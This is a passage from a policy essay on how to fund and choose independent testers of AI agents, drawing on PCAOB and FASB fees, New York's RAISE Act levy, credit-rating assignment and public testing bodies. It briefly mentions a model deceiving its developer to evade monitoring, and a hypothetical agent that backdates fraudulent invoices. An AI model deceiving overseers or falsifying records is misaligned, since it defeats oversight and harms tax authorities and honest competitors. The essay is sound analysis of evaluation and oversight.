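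The PCAOB's *Section 7. Funding* sets the rules for dividing the bill. A company's share is its average market value over the previous calendar year, divided by the total for all the companies that pay. A company with 1% of the total would owe about $2.8 million this year. Companies worth $75 million or less pay nothing. Investment funds pay only if they are worth more than $500 million, and the formula counts a tenth of their value. Brokers and dealers with more than $5 million in net capital divide their part of the fee in proportion to that capital.

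The board explained these choices in a filing reproduced in the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2003). The board considered charging by size fair because a company's size roughly indicates how complicated its audit is. Funds got the discount because their audits are simpler, and a comparison of audit fees supported a rate of about a tenth. The board left out companies without reliable public share prices. It also did not count preferred stock, because separating the kinds that resemble shares from those that resemble debt would have been too much work.

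A company has 30 days to pay before interest accrues at 6% a year. If it still hasn't paid after 90 days and a second invoice, the board may report it to the SEC, and failure to pay violates federal securities law. The most effective sanction is probably that the company's auditor may not sign a clean opinion on its accounts while the fee is overdue, except during a short grace period when the company needs the opinion for an SEC filing. Accounting firms objected to this in 2003 and suggested that the board refer late payers to the SEC instead. The board replied that the SEC had limited resources and other priorities, so referral alone would be an unreliable way to collect.

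### What the fee leaves alone

The fee pays for setting audit standards and for inspecting and disciplining auditors, but not for the audits themselves. Each public company still chooses and pays its own auditor, which is the arrangement that worried Congress after Enron. However, an auditor who goes easy on a client now faces an inspector whose salary doesn't come from that client or from the auditor.

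For the manufacturer's purchasing agent, a similar levy could pay a public-interest body to write the rule on backdated invoices and to inspect the IVOs that test agents against it. Of the three payments behind the agent's behavior, the levy would replace the one for standards. The developer would still hire and pay the IVO, though proposals such as the AI Assessment Fund would use pooled money for testing as well.

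Inspection can still improve tests that the developer pays for. An inspector could pick 50 of an IVO's invoice tests, run them again on the same agent and ask about any large differences. The PCAOB similarly selects particular audits and reviews the work behind them. According to its *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*, it expects to have 817 staff at the end of 2026. Inspection on this scale therefore needs a much larger organization than any AI evaluator mentioned so far except Accenture.

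### The fee for writing accounting rules

Section 109 created a second fee, which gets less attention but is closer to what a conduct standard would need. It funds the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes the accounting rules American companies follow. If the manufacturer is a US public company, its duty to book December's goods in December ultimately comes from those rules.

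FASB used to depend on people with a stake in its decisions. Before 2002, its income came from publication sales and contributions, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery*. Most of the contributions came from public accountants, with substantial amounts from the companies that prepare accounts and very little from the investors who read them. FASB stopped taking contributions at the end of 2002, before the fee that replaced them had started. According to Accounting Today's *No more donations*, its parent foundation drew $3.75 million from reserves that year and another $1.75 million in January 2003. An AI standards body that moved from donations to a levy would need similar reserves. The PCAOB had none when it started, so Congress let the Treasury advance its first-year costs from unspent SEC money.

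FASB's fee is meant to provide "an independent, stable source of funding", according to section 109, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Accounting standards* provisions. The SEC reviews the fee but doesn't approve FASB's budget, although it does approve the PCAOB's. FASB may also earn money in other ways, such as selling publications, if the SEC judges that this doesn't threaten its independence. The SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025) notes that FASB takes no contributions from the accounting profession. The PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the PCAOB collects the fee for FASB and applies the same ban on clean audit opinions to companies whose payments are overdue.

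Writing rules costs much less than inspecting the people who check whether the rules are followed. CFO Dive (2026) put FASB's 2026 budget at $55.3 million and said the total fee companies pay had fallen 11% from $32.8 million. That makes the fee about $29 million, a little over half the budget. In 2024, 8,706 companies paid $42.9 million, an average of about $4,900 each. The largest paid far more than that, but with thousands of payers, FASB doesn't depend heavily on any one of them.

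### New York's charge on AI developers

The closest thing to a levy on AI developers in American law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will be run by a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the department will charge "large frontier developers" for the cost "in pro rata shares". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

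The act does not specify the basis for the developers' pro rata shares. The department could divide the bill by revenue, by computing power or equally among the developers. It can presumably choose the basis by rule, since it has broad rulemaking power, as the law firm DWT notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Congress gave the PCAOB much less discretion, since section 109 specifies market value as the basis for dividing the fee among public companies.

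New York has a strong means of collecting its levy, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. The PCAOB uses the audit opinion in a similar way, since a company needs one and can't properly obtain it until it pays.

The money can pay for the office's overheads and staff, who will receive reports of serious safety incidents, read developers' summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, maintain a public list of large developers and, from 2028, write an annual report. The act limits the charge to the cost of administering the act's obligations, none of which requires the office to test models or hire someone to test them. Developers must explain how they use outside assessors, but they choose the assessors and decide how much work to give them.

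So the levy doesn't fund a conduct standard for agents. Each large developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state can seek penalties if the developer fails to follow it, so in effect the levy will help enforce rules that the payers wrote. The thresholds for catastrophic risk are the same as in the FRONTIER Act, and an agent backdating an invoice wouldn't meet them. The office will hear about one kind of agent misconduct, because developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The office can also recommend changes to the law in its annual report, and the legislature could add conduct standards later.

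Federal action could stop the charge before it produces much evidence. DWT warns that New York's law could be a prime target in the Trump administration's effort to challenge state AI laws.

### A worked example

Suppose Congress created a body to write and test conduct standards for AI agents, and paid for it with a levy on developers' revenue from AI. If B is the body's budget, Rᵢ is the revenue of developer i, and ΣR is the combined revenue of all the developers that pay, then:

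Developer i pays B × Rᵢ / ΣR

If three hypothetical developers, numbered 1 to 3, had revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion, each would pay 0.306% of its revenue to fund a budget of $306.0 million, the size of this year's PCAOB fee. If Developer 2 then lost a customer that spends $1 billion a year because its purchasing agent kept refusing to backdate invoices, that customer might switch to Developer 1 or give up on AI agents altogether.

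| | Revenue at the start | Levy at the start | Levy if the customer switches to Developer 1 | Levy if the customer stops buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | $60 billion | $183.6 million | $186.7 million | $185.5 million |
| Developer 2 | $30 billion | $91.8 million | $88.7 million | $89.6 million |
| Developer 3 | $10 billion | $30.6 million | $30.6 million | $30.9 million |
| Total | $100 billion | $306.0 million | $306.0 million | $306.0 million |

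The body has the same budget in all three cases. If the customer leaves the market, the rate rises slightly, to 0.309%, and the other two developers pay the difference. The staff who wrote the backdating rule therefore lose nothing when a customer objects to it. They would have more to fear if a developer employed them, or if the body depended on donations from Developer 2.

This protection comes from fixing the budget first and dividing it afterwards. A levy at a fixed rate of 0.306% would bring in only $302.9 million once the customer left the market, so the body would have a small financial stake in the industry's sales. That stake could become large over a few years of rapid growth or a bad crash.

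Developer 2, by contrast, has lost $1 billion in revenue and saved at most about $3 million in levy payments, so it still has nearly as much reason to want a looser rule. The levy can keep the rule's author from sharing that interest, but some other part of the law would have to make the developer adopt the rule.

The three developers also differ from the 8,706 companies that paid FASB in 2024. Developer 1 pays 60% of the total and will notice every increase. It can't withhold the money, but it can hire lobbyists to argue for a smaller budget or a different formula, and its $183.6 million share would justify hiring many of them.

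A body that only wrote rules would cost much less. If its budget matched FASB's entire 2026 budget of $55.3 million, the levy would be about 0.055% of the three developers' revenue. In the larger example, most of the money would go to inspection and testing, which would also need the most technical staff.

### Revenue, computing power or capital spending

Market value works as a levy base for the PCAOB because its payers are public companies with published share prices. It would work badly for AI developers, because some are private and the value of others depends mostly on businesses such as advertising or office software. The PCAOB's reasoning from 2003 is still useful, though. A levy base should roughly reflect how much oversight each payer needs, and the collector should be able to measure it without dispute.

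Revenue from AI products does fairly well on the first test. A developer that sells more agents will usually have more of them in use, and so more chances for one to receive a dubious instruction. Accountants already check total revenue, but the part that comes from AI is hard to separate out. A company may include an agent in an office subscription at no extra charge, and a developer that sells through a cloud company might record either the full price or only its own share.

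Using total company revenue would avoid some of this, but it could distort the shares badly. Suppose Developer 3, which sells the fewest agents of the three, belongs to an advertising group with total revenue of $400 billion. Its share of the $306.0 million would rise from $30.6 million to about $250 million. New York counts affiliates' revenue when it decides who is a large developer. If its department used the same figure to divide the bill, companies with big businesses outside AI would pay for most of the office.

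One advantage of basing the levy on computing power is that lawmakers already use it to decide which models the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act cover. New York's count includes later fine-tuning, so developers near the threshold already have to track their compute. A levy on training compute would also reach a company that has trained a powerful model but hasn't sold anything yet, which makes sense because catastrophic risk can arise before a model is on sale.

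Training compute is a poor measure of agents' everyday conduct, because a model takes the same computing power to train whether ten companies use it for bookkeeping or ten million do. The computing power that agents use while they work would track their activity better, but developers and cloud companies hold much of that information, and no outside accountant routinely verifies it. A charge on all computing would also fall on safety tests, though at these rates it probably wouldn't discourage many.

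Capital spending is the weakest of the three. It appears in audited accounts, but it rises and falls sharply as companies build data centers. A levy based on it would also fall on the wrong firms, because a developer that rents its computers has little capital spending, while the company that owns them may have a great deal but no say in how the developer's agents behave. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of spending on AI development is better in this respect, since it can count rent and salaries. Even so, a developer that spends heavily on research may have few agents in use.

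A sensible compromise would use computing power to decide who pays and AI revenue to decide how much. Averaging revenue over a year or more would keep one good quarter from producing an unexpectedly large bill. Firms below a minimum size could pay nothing, as under the PCAOB's rules.

A levy doesn't have to fall on the people who follow the rules. FASB's sister body, the Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB), writes accounting rules for state and local governments, but securities dealers that trade municipal bonds pay for much of its work. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-08* (2026) sets this year's charge at $15.75 million, out of a GASB budget of about $20 million, and FINRA bills the dealers every quarter. The AI equivalent might be a charge on cloud companies based on how many agents they host. They would probably object that they didn't write the agents' rules, but bond dealers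 already pay for GASB without writing the governments' accounts.

### Who really pays, and who doesn't

Developers would pass some of the levy on to their customers. If they passed on all of it in the first example, a manufacturer that spends $1 million a year on agents would pay an extra $3,060. Developers can raise prices more easily when their competitors also pay the levy, but customers who can move to a provider outside the levy will limit the increase.

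The formula also affects small developers more than the average rate suggests. When a developer earns another dollar, its share of total revenue rises, but the total rises too, which lowers the rate for everyone. The largest developer benefits most from the lower rate. In the example, another dollar of revenue adds about 0.12 cents to Developer 1's levy and about 0.28 cents to Developer 3's. This gives Developer 1 a slight advantage in pricing new business, although the amounts are too small to matter much.

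The levy would still serve its purpose even though customers would bear part of the cost, because the manufacturer couldn't cut off the standards body's funding by complaining about its rule on invoices. The body's independence depends more on who can withhold the money than on where it originally came from.

It is harder to apply a levy to open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and may earn little or nothing when a business runs it. New York's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for modification or copying, so publishing a model doesn't by itself exempt its developer from the act. But the developer must also pass the $500 million revenue threshold to be covered. According to DWT, companies that only host other developers' models, or build applications on them, don't count as frontier developers. A hosting company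 could therefore sell a billion dollars' worth of access to someone else's open model and owe New York nothing. A charge on hosts would close much of that gap, but it wouldn't cover a manufacturer that runs the model on its own machines.

That manufacturer could also retrain the model so that it never refuses. The levy would be a very small part of its reason for doing so, since a 0.3% charge is trivial next to the cost of running its own system. Even a levy that covered every sale would not prevent this, because the customer would change the agent's behavior after the developer and the checker had finished their work.

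A levy also needs leverage over foreign developers. The PCAOB can charge foreign companies because they want access to American investors, and for some Canadian companies it counts shares traded anywhere, not just in the United States. New York similarly covers models that operate even partly in the state, so a foreign developer with paying customers there has business to lose. A foreign developer that only posts its model online might ignore the levy. A national levy could follow the PCAOB's approach and require someone within U.S. jurisdiction to check for payment. For example, American cloud companies could have to confirm that a developer has paid before they host its model for business customers.

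### A fee or a tax

In ordinary legal usage, a fee pays for a service or for the cost of overseeing the payer, while a tax raises money for public purposes. The difference affects who may set the charge and what the money may pay for. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), a federal agency had charged cable companies fees to recover the cost of regulating them. The Supreme Court held that the agency could charge for the value the companies received, but not for benefits to the public, because the power to tax belongs to Congress and the fee statute had not clearly delegated it.

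A conduct standard for AI agents would do badly under that test. The rule against backdating mostly protects the tax office and honest competitors, and the developer that pays for it may lose customers. An agency would therefore have a weak legal case for funding such standards through a general power to charge fees. Congress could authorize the levy explicitly, and the Court has since made that easier to defend. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld compulsory contributions from telecommunications companies to a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, and rejected the argument that a scheme must meet a stricter test because it raises revenue.

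The PCAOB's fee shows that a charge can remain disputed even if it isn't called a tax. Under the U.S. Code, the money is not "public monies of the United States", and the board doesn't need an annual appropriation from Congress. Yet King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) quotes the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, saying the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers". Peirce (2023), an SEC commissioner who still criticizes the board's spending, complained that the PCAOB answers only to the SEC and not to the congressional appropriations process.

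The White House budget office also applies the government's automatic spending cuts to the fee. In 2026 this meant holding back $20.6 million, while $22.8 million held back in 2025 became available again. The SEC lowered the fee by the $2.2 million difference. The same rule could apply to a new AI levy unless Congress exempted it.

In New York, the wording of the charge limits its use more immediately than any distinction between fees and taxes. If the Department of Financial Services tried to use the charge to fund a $300 million testing program, developers could argue that the program had nothing to do with administering the act. The legislature would first have to make writing or testing conduct standards part of the office's job.

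## The case for having a regulator or fund choose the checker

A levy like the PCAOB's lets each company choose its own auditor. Under assignment, a regulator or fund chooses the checker, even if the checked party still pays. In 2010 Congress came close to imposing assignment on the credit rating industry, where letting issuers choose their own raters had just failed badly.

### How issuers shopped for ratings

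Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled mortgages and other loans and sold investors securities backed by the pools. A credit rating agency graded each security, with AAA for the safest. The issuer chose and paid the agency, and could try another if the first wouldn't give a AAA rating. Dyess (2015), in *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*, adds that agencies advised issuers on how to earn higher grades, and that mortgage securities brought them about three times the fees of ordinary corporate and government bonds.

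Many large institutional investors couldn't ignore credit ratings because regulations restricted them to highly rated securities. About 90% of the mortgage securities that agencies rated in 2006 and 2007 later fell below investment grade, according to Dyess. Having investors pay for ratings would have created a different conflict of interest. AFSCME (2011), a public employees' union with members in more than 150 pension systems, told the SEC that an investor who already owns a security may not want it downgraded.

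### The Franken amendment

Senators Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, proposed that issuers keep paying for credit ratings but no longer choose the agency. In May 2010 the Senate passed a version of the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, that included their amendment. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) describes the scheme in detail.

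The SEC would have created a Credit Rating Agency Board as a self-regulatory organization, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its industry under SEC supervision. The SEC would have appointed the first members for four-year terms and then written procedures for electing their successors. The board would have needed an odd number of members, with a majority representing investors and at least one member from the issuers, one from the rating agencies and one independent. If nobody filled two roles, the smallest possible board would have had seven members, four of them representing investors.

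An agency that wanted work would have applied to the board for each category of structured product. It would have had to describe its institutional and technical capacity, disclose any exemptions from SEC requirements, and supply whatever else the board asked for.

The amendment would have barred issuers from asking an agency directly for a first rating. They would have had to ask the board, which would pick one of the qualified agencies. That agency could refuse if it explained why in writing, and the board would then pick another. The board would have had to start assigning ratings within a year of its members' selection.

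The amendment let the board decide how to pick agencies, including by lottery or rotation, but barred it from considering the issuer's preference. It required the board to evaluate, at least once a year, how each agency's rated securities had performed, how accurate the agency was compared with others, and how well its methods worked. The board also had to consider feedback from institutional investors and a way to give agencies more or less work according to their record. If it had chosen a lottery, it might therefore have given agencies with better records higher odds.

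Agencies would have set their own fees unless the board decided that fees needed rules, and then the SEC would have determined what was reasonable. Some rule would probably have been necessary, because an issuer that can't change agencies has little power to bargain. Better Markets (2011), a nonprofit that campaigns for financial regulation, thought the structure of the fee might matter more than who paid it. Everyone's fees in a bond deal come out of the same pool of money, so it may make little difference whether the issuer or the investors formally pay. But an agency that earns more by rating more deals has a reason to keep risky deals coming. The group suggested that the SEC study fees that depend on how well a rating holds up over the long term.

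### What Congress enacted instead

According to Dyess, an outcry from the rating industry led to the amendment's removal. In its place, section 939F of the final act gave the SEC two years to study and report on the conflicts of interest in rating structured products, the feasibility of assignment, ways to measure accuracy, and other ways to pay agencies. After that, the SEC "shall, by rule" establish a system that prevents issuers from choosing who gives the first rating. It had to use the Senate's design unless it determined that an alternative would better serve the public interest and protect investors.

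The same provision qualified what looks like an order by telling the SEC to act "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", and it set a deadline for the study but none for the rule. Hall (2013), in *Opening Statement of Stephen Hall*, argued on behalf of Better Markets that the SEC could reject the Senate's system only if it found a better one. Even the amendment's sponsors described the duty more loosely. *Sens. Wicker, Franken Push SEC to Implement Credit Ratings Industry Reform* (2013), a press release from the Office of Senator Roger Wicker, refers to additional measures the SEC would take if it determined that investors and the public needed them.

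### The SEC staff's doubts

The SEC's staff delivered their report in December 2012, five months late. They had reviewed 32 comment letters, six of them from rating agencies, according to JD Supra. According to the law firm Orrick, they examined three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing program that encourages agencies to publish ratings nobody hired them to produce, and other ways of paying agencies. The staff recommended that the SEC hold a roundtable to discuss all three.

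The staff doubted that assignment would do much to reduce the conflict of interest, because issuers could still buy extra ratings from agencies they chose themselves. Some agencies might also decline to apply for assignments. Even if most took part, the market might change little, since the three largest agencies had issued about 94% of the outstanding ratings on structured products.

Supporters had anticipated the problem with extra ratings. Better Markets conceded in 2011 that if investors distrusted the assigned agency, the issuer might buy a second rating from a better-known one, making the assigned rating matter less than expected. It proposed strict qualifying standards so that investors would have more confidence in whichever agency the board assigned. By 2013 Hall was listing the freedom to buy extra ratings among the system's advantages.

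The damage from an extra rating depends on how investors use it. If the assigned agency gives a product an A and the issuer then buys an AAA from another agency, investors can see the disagreement and discount the AAA. But if a pension fund's rules accept any AAA, the fund can still buy the product despite the assigned agency's lower rating.

Americans for Financial Reform (2011), a coalition of more than 250 organizations that supported assignment, pointed out that an issuer that drew a strict agency could also shop for a lenient one by withdrawing the product, rearranging the loans slightly and drawing again. Eight agencies held the right registration at the time. If three of them were lenient and each agency was equally likely to be drawn, an issuer would have a 38% chance of drawing a lenient one on the first try and a 76% chance within three tries.

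The coalition wanted close oversight to prevent this. It also warned against judging agencies only by results, because a bad mortgage security can take years to fail, and by then similar ones may have spread through the financial system. It thought the assigning body should also examine agencies' methods and their analysts' training.

The rating agencies and banks objected on broader grounds, which Franken (2011) summarized in a letter to the SEC. Moody's argued that every business model for rating has conflicts of interest, Standard & Poor's argued that assignment would create new ones, and Morgan Stanley argued that it would raise investors' costs. Franken called such claims unconvincing and cited SEC examinations, which had found that every registered agency sometimes failed to follow its rating procedures. This is good evidence of a problem, but it doesn't show that an assigned agency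 would follow its procedures any better.

### The rule that never came

The SEC held its roundtable on 14 May 2013. The *Credit Ratings Roundtable Agenda* included questions that anyone designing an assignment system has to answer, such as how to measure past performance, what conflicts of interest the assigning board would have, and what would happen if eligible agencies stayed out. In July, Franken and Wicker urged the SEC to adopt whichever proposal or combination would best remove the conflicts of interest in credit ratings.

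The SEC never made an assignment rule. The law firm Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* lists the study and the roundtable but no later rulemaking. *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete*, a policy paper in the SEC's files, includes random assignment among the reforms the SEC still needed to carry out. The instruction to the SEC is in the U.S. Code section *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings*.

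Nobody knows whether assigned ratings would have been more accurate. An AI law that copied section 939F could easily produce a study but no rule. Legislators could reduce that risk by setting a deadline for the rule as well as the study, with a default system that takes effect if the regulator misses the rule's deadline.

### Assigning AI checkers

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared 13 kinds of audit, from organic food labeling to nursing home inspections, to draw lessons for AI auditing. They concluded that having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors of AI systems, or having a central fund pay them, would bring significant benefits. They also saw a case for an oversight board, like the PCAOB, to monitor auditors and set the scope and standards of their work. The board could decide whether auditors must rotate and whether they may sell other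 services to the companies they audit.

Having a regulator choose a private auditor would be unusual, and none of the 13 schemes they compared does it. In nine, the audited party chooses and pays a private auditor. In the other four, a regulator chooses the auditors, but they are public. Kalkar and colleagues found a closer precedent in Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority can order a regulated firm to undergo a review by an outside "skilled person". Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases.

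In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press a central AI Assessment Fund, to which leading developers might each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate top companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million, about as much as a large American company pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors and set their minimum qualifications. Assessors would have to move on from a developer after a set period and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

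Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to recruit the fund's founding members and provide its initial funding. That would let the fund start quickly, but the plan doesn't require developers to join or stay, so one that disliked its assessor could stop contributing.

### A compulsory fund with an independent administrator

Kalkar and colleagues, who have worked out the mechanics in the most detail, would make payment compulsory. An oversight body would decide which IVOs qualify and review the quality of their work. A separately governed fund administrator within that body would collect the money and select, assign and pay the IVOs. Neither developers nor IVOs could help govern it. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, as the SEC does for the PCAOB, and outside auditors would examine its accounts every year and publish the results.

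Developers would pay in advance, on a sliding scale. The levies described earlier divide a budget according to companies' size, but this fee would depend mainly on the expected work, including how much a developer's models change and how complex they are to assess. Businesses that use AI would also contribute as IVOs began to assess their systems. The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

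- core verification, which pays for the ordinary assessments
- a protected reserve for repeating tests and responding to incidents, which neither the payers nor the original IVO could veto
- shared methods, training and grants for new entrants
- public reporting of combined findings
- administration and oversight, including appeals and financial audits

Assessments would go out to tender, and each IVO would submit an evaluation plan. Members of the allocation committee would serve fixed terms and disclose their conflicts of interest. The committee would first reject plans that fell short on method, security, expertise or staffing, then compare the costs of the rest. If several IVOs were good enough, the committee would rotate among them or select competitively, considering the oversight body's reviews of their earlier work. A developer could object that an IVO had a documented conflict of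 interest or lacked a necessary qualification, but it couldn't choose a replacement.

The administrator would pay the IVO for each completed stage, provided that certified evaluators had done the work and had either followed the plan or justified any changes. The administrator wouldn't need to see the findings. The IVO would earn nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more failures.

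This separates powers well, but it requires a lot of new institutions. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of them, including the fund administrator, don't yet exist or have no mandate for this work.

### Lottery, rotation, merit or tender

Whatever method a regulator or fund uses to assign checkers, a checker has less reason to please the developer, because the developer can't reward it with the next test. The methods differ more in how much they encourage checkers to please the regulator or fund, and in whether they reward careful work.

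| Method | Pleasing the developer | Pleasing the assigner | Doing careful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Brings no extra tests | Matters mainly for staying qualified | Earns nothing extra |
| Rotation | Brings no extra tests, though long terms can breed familiarity | Matters mainly for staying qualified | A successor may expose mistakes, but must first learn the system |
| Merit | Brings no extra tests unless the developer's opinion affects the score | Matters a great deal | Pays if the score measures accuracy |
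| Open tender | Brings no extra tests | Matters a great deal when writing the plan | A careful plan can win, but price competition can lead to thin work |

Suppose five checkers share 1,000 tests a year and receive $50,000 for each. A careless test costs the checker $30,000 and a careful one costs $35,000. In an equal lottery each checker gets 200 tests, so a careless checker makes $4 million and a careful one makes $3 million. If a merit system moves 50 tests from the careless checker to the careful one, their profits become $3 million and $3.75 million. A lottery could also make carelessness less profitable than care, but only if the careless checker faced more than a 25% chance of losing the year's profit, or a smaller chance of losing several years' worth.

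Merit is hard to measure. AFSCME wanted the best rating agencies to receive more assignments, with investors and other users of ratings helping to define quality. For AI agents, the assigner could order backchecks, in which another checker repeats the measurements to see whether the first one reported truthfully. Repeating a batch of invoice tests might take only days, so merit should be easier to judge for agents' everyday conduct than for mortgage ratings or safeguards against rare catastrophes. If checkers were scored simply by the number of faults they found, they would have a reason to exaggerate those faults.

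The evidence for rotating auditors is mixed, according to Raji and colleagues. In one study of financial audits, companies corrected their accounts more often in the first two years after a new audit partner took over, which suggests that a new partner can help. But an auditor who stays longer learns more about how the company works.

Tenders have a different weakness, which is that an IVO can write an excellent plan and then have junior staff carry it out quickly. Kalkar and colleagues guard against this by tying payment to the plan and using later quality reviews in future selections, so their tender includes a good deal of merit-based selection.

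None of these methods stops a developer from rewarding a checker with other business. If a fund assigned Accenture to test Claude, Accenture would still earn fees from installing Claude at other companies. An assignment system therefore needs a rule like the one proposed by Raji and colleagues, who would let their oversight board ban checkers from selling other services. It also needs enough qualified checkers. With only two IVOs in a lottery, a conflict of interest at one would leave only the other.

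A checker's wish to please whoever assigns it does no harm if the assigner wants accurate results. Franken's board would have had an investor majority, and investors generally lose money when ratings are too high. Buyers of AI agents would be a less reliable majority, since some of them, like the manufacturer, want a lax agent. A committee that assigns checkers for agents would therefore need members who represent people other than the buyers and sellers.

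### The invoice under a pooled fund

Under the design by Kalkar and colleagues, lawmakers would first decide that agents handling financial records, such as the manufacturer's purchasing agent, need independent assessment. A standards body would then write the criteria but, like the lawmakers, would not run the tests. One criterion might be that the agent must refuse to falsify an invoice date but should offer to record an accrual if the goods arrived in December.

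The fund administrator would invite plans from qualified IVOs. Suppose one IVO proposes 1,000 staged requests, half of them fraudulent and half lawful but clumsily worded, for $200,000. A second proposes 600 staged requests and a review of real customer logs for $180,000. A third offers to interview the developer's staff for $40,000. The committee would reject the interviews as inadequate before considering price. It would then choose between the other two based on their merits, cost and past reviews, or by rotation if they were about equal. The developer could object to the first IVO if it also consulted for a rival, but not because it was known to be strict.

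Suppose the first IVO wins and finds that the agent backdates 40 of the 500 fraudulent invoices and refuses 90 of the 500 lawful requests. It would receive the same $200,000 if both numbers were zero. Its findings would go to the developer and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court where necessary. If a fraud case later cast doubt on the results, the administrator could use the protected reserve to pay another IVO to repeat the tests, and the developer couldn't block this.

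The findings would apply only to the version and use that the IVO tested, so an updated agent would need a new review. A developer that drew a strict IVO could then release a slightly altered agent and hope for a more lenient one, which would bring back the trick that Americans for Financial Reform warned about. The administrator could prevent this by assigning an IVO to the product for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and having the assignment cover new versions even if the developer renamed them.

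The developer could also hire a friendlier tester and show customers that tester's report, much as issuers could have bought extra ratings. To prevent this from undermining the assigned report, the law could require regulators to rely only on the assigned IVO's findings when deciding whether the agent may handle financial records.

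## The case for testing by public bodies

A private checker has to win its next assignment even when a fund assigns the work, but a public body that employs its own testers does not. An official who reports that a purchasing agent backdates invoices earns the same salary as one who reports that it behaves well, and the developer has no contract to cancel. Governments have their own interests as promoters and buyers of AI, but they have no interest in winning fees from the next test.

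Public testers can also have advantages that private ones usually lack. Staff with security clearances can use intelligence about foreign hackers or details of weapons. A legislature can let officials demand access to a model and punish a refusal. Taxpayers also have a good claim to see the results because they paid for them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives car safety as the example to follow, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards.

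The tax office's confidential case files might help a public tester with the backdated invoice, where a security clearance wouldn't be much use. The files record how real companies falsify dates, and the law could let the tester base its staged requests on them without giving taxpayers' records to a private firm.

### Why markets pay for too little testing

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and if it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. Published test results fit this description well. In *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of such a good a society should buy. It should keep buying until the benefits of one more unit, added up over everyone who gains, equal the cost:

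MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MBᵢ is the benefit to person i of one more unit, and MC is the cost of that unit. A private buyer compares the whole cost with only their own benefit, which is one of the terms on the left.

Suppose a thorough test of a popular purchasing agent costs $200,000, and the results are worth $500 each to 2,000 businesses that send invoices to companies using it. The test is worth $1 million in total, but no single business would pay more than $500, and each would prefer that the others paid. A tester could sell the results by subscription, but some businesses would then go without them, even though sharing the report with one more business costs almost nothing.

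*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the related problem that AI developers may impose costs on people who never agreed to bear them. In the invoice case, the tax office bears those costs.

Private funders pay for some testing, such as the testing for AIUC-1 certificates and the crash ratings that car insurers funded. They are much less likely to pay for a test if the result would probably embarrass its only potential funder.

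Private firms also have little reason to share good testing methods with competitors, but Britain's AISI gives away its evaluation software, Inspect. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, and that with continued government support it could make it much cheaper for new testing firms to enter the market.

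These arguments are stronger for public funding than for testing by public employees, because a government could buy the $200,000 test from an IVO and publish the results.

### When other industries use public inspectors

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU, to find a rule for who should do the auditing. The regimes covered aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defense contractors. The researchers rated each industry low, medium or high on seven conditions, using rough proxies. For example, they used the length of the relevant technical standards to estimate uncertainty about risk, and auditors' salaries to estimate how rare their skills were.

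Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where a few firms dominated the market and where criticality was high. Criticality here combines the possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of verifying a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information involved. In aviation, officials help develop the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. Radio devices are less dangerous and far too numerous for officials to test each one, so private auditors do the testing and the public body checks the auditors.

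From these cases Stein and colleagues derived a three-step procedure:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access. Private firms become more attractive when there are many audits and little sensitive information.
3. Match the auditor to the task. Different parties can develop the test, collect the evidence and judge it.

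For AI, they recommend that public bodies be directly involved in evaluating critical risks when the work requires sensitive information or access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could handle audits of a developer's governance, most security audits, and simpler black-box tests, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs.

A test of the purchasing agent would be black-box and would need little money and no secret information. The procedure therefore seems to favor private checkers, although Stein and colleagues designed it for models and excluded products built on them.

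There is still a case for having a public body do the testing at first. Stein and colleagues would let companies choose their own auditors only for well-understood risks with standardized tests, and nobody has yet standardized tests of everyday agent conduct. In aviation and health care, public bodies learned from their access to companies, wrote more standardized guidelines and gradually left more of the auditing to private firms. An AI institute could similarly develop the invoice test, run it for a few years and then license others to run it.

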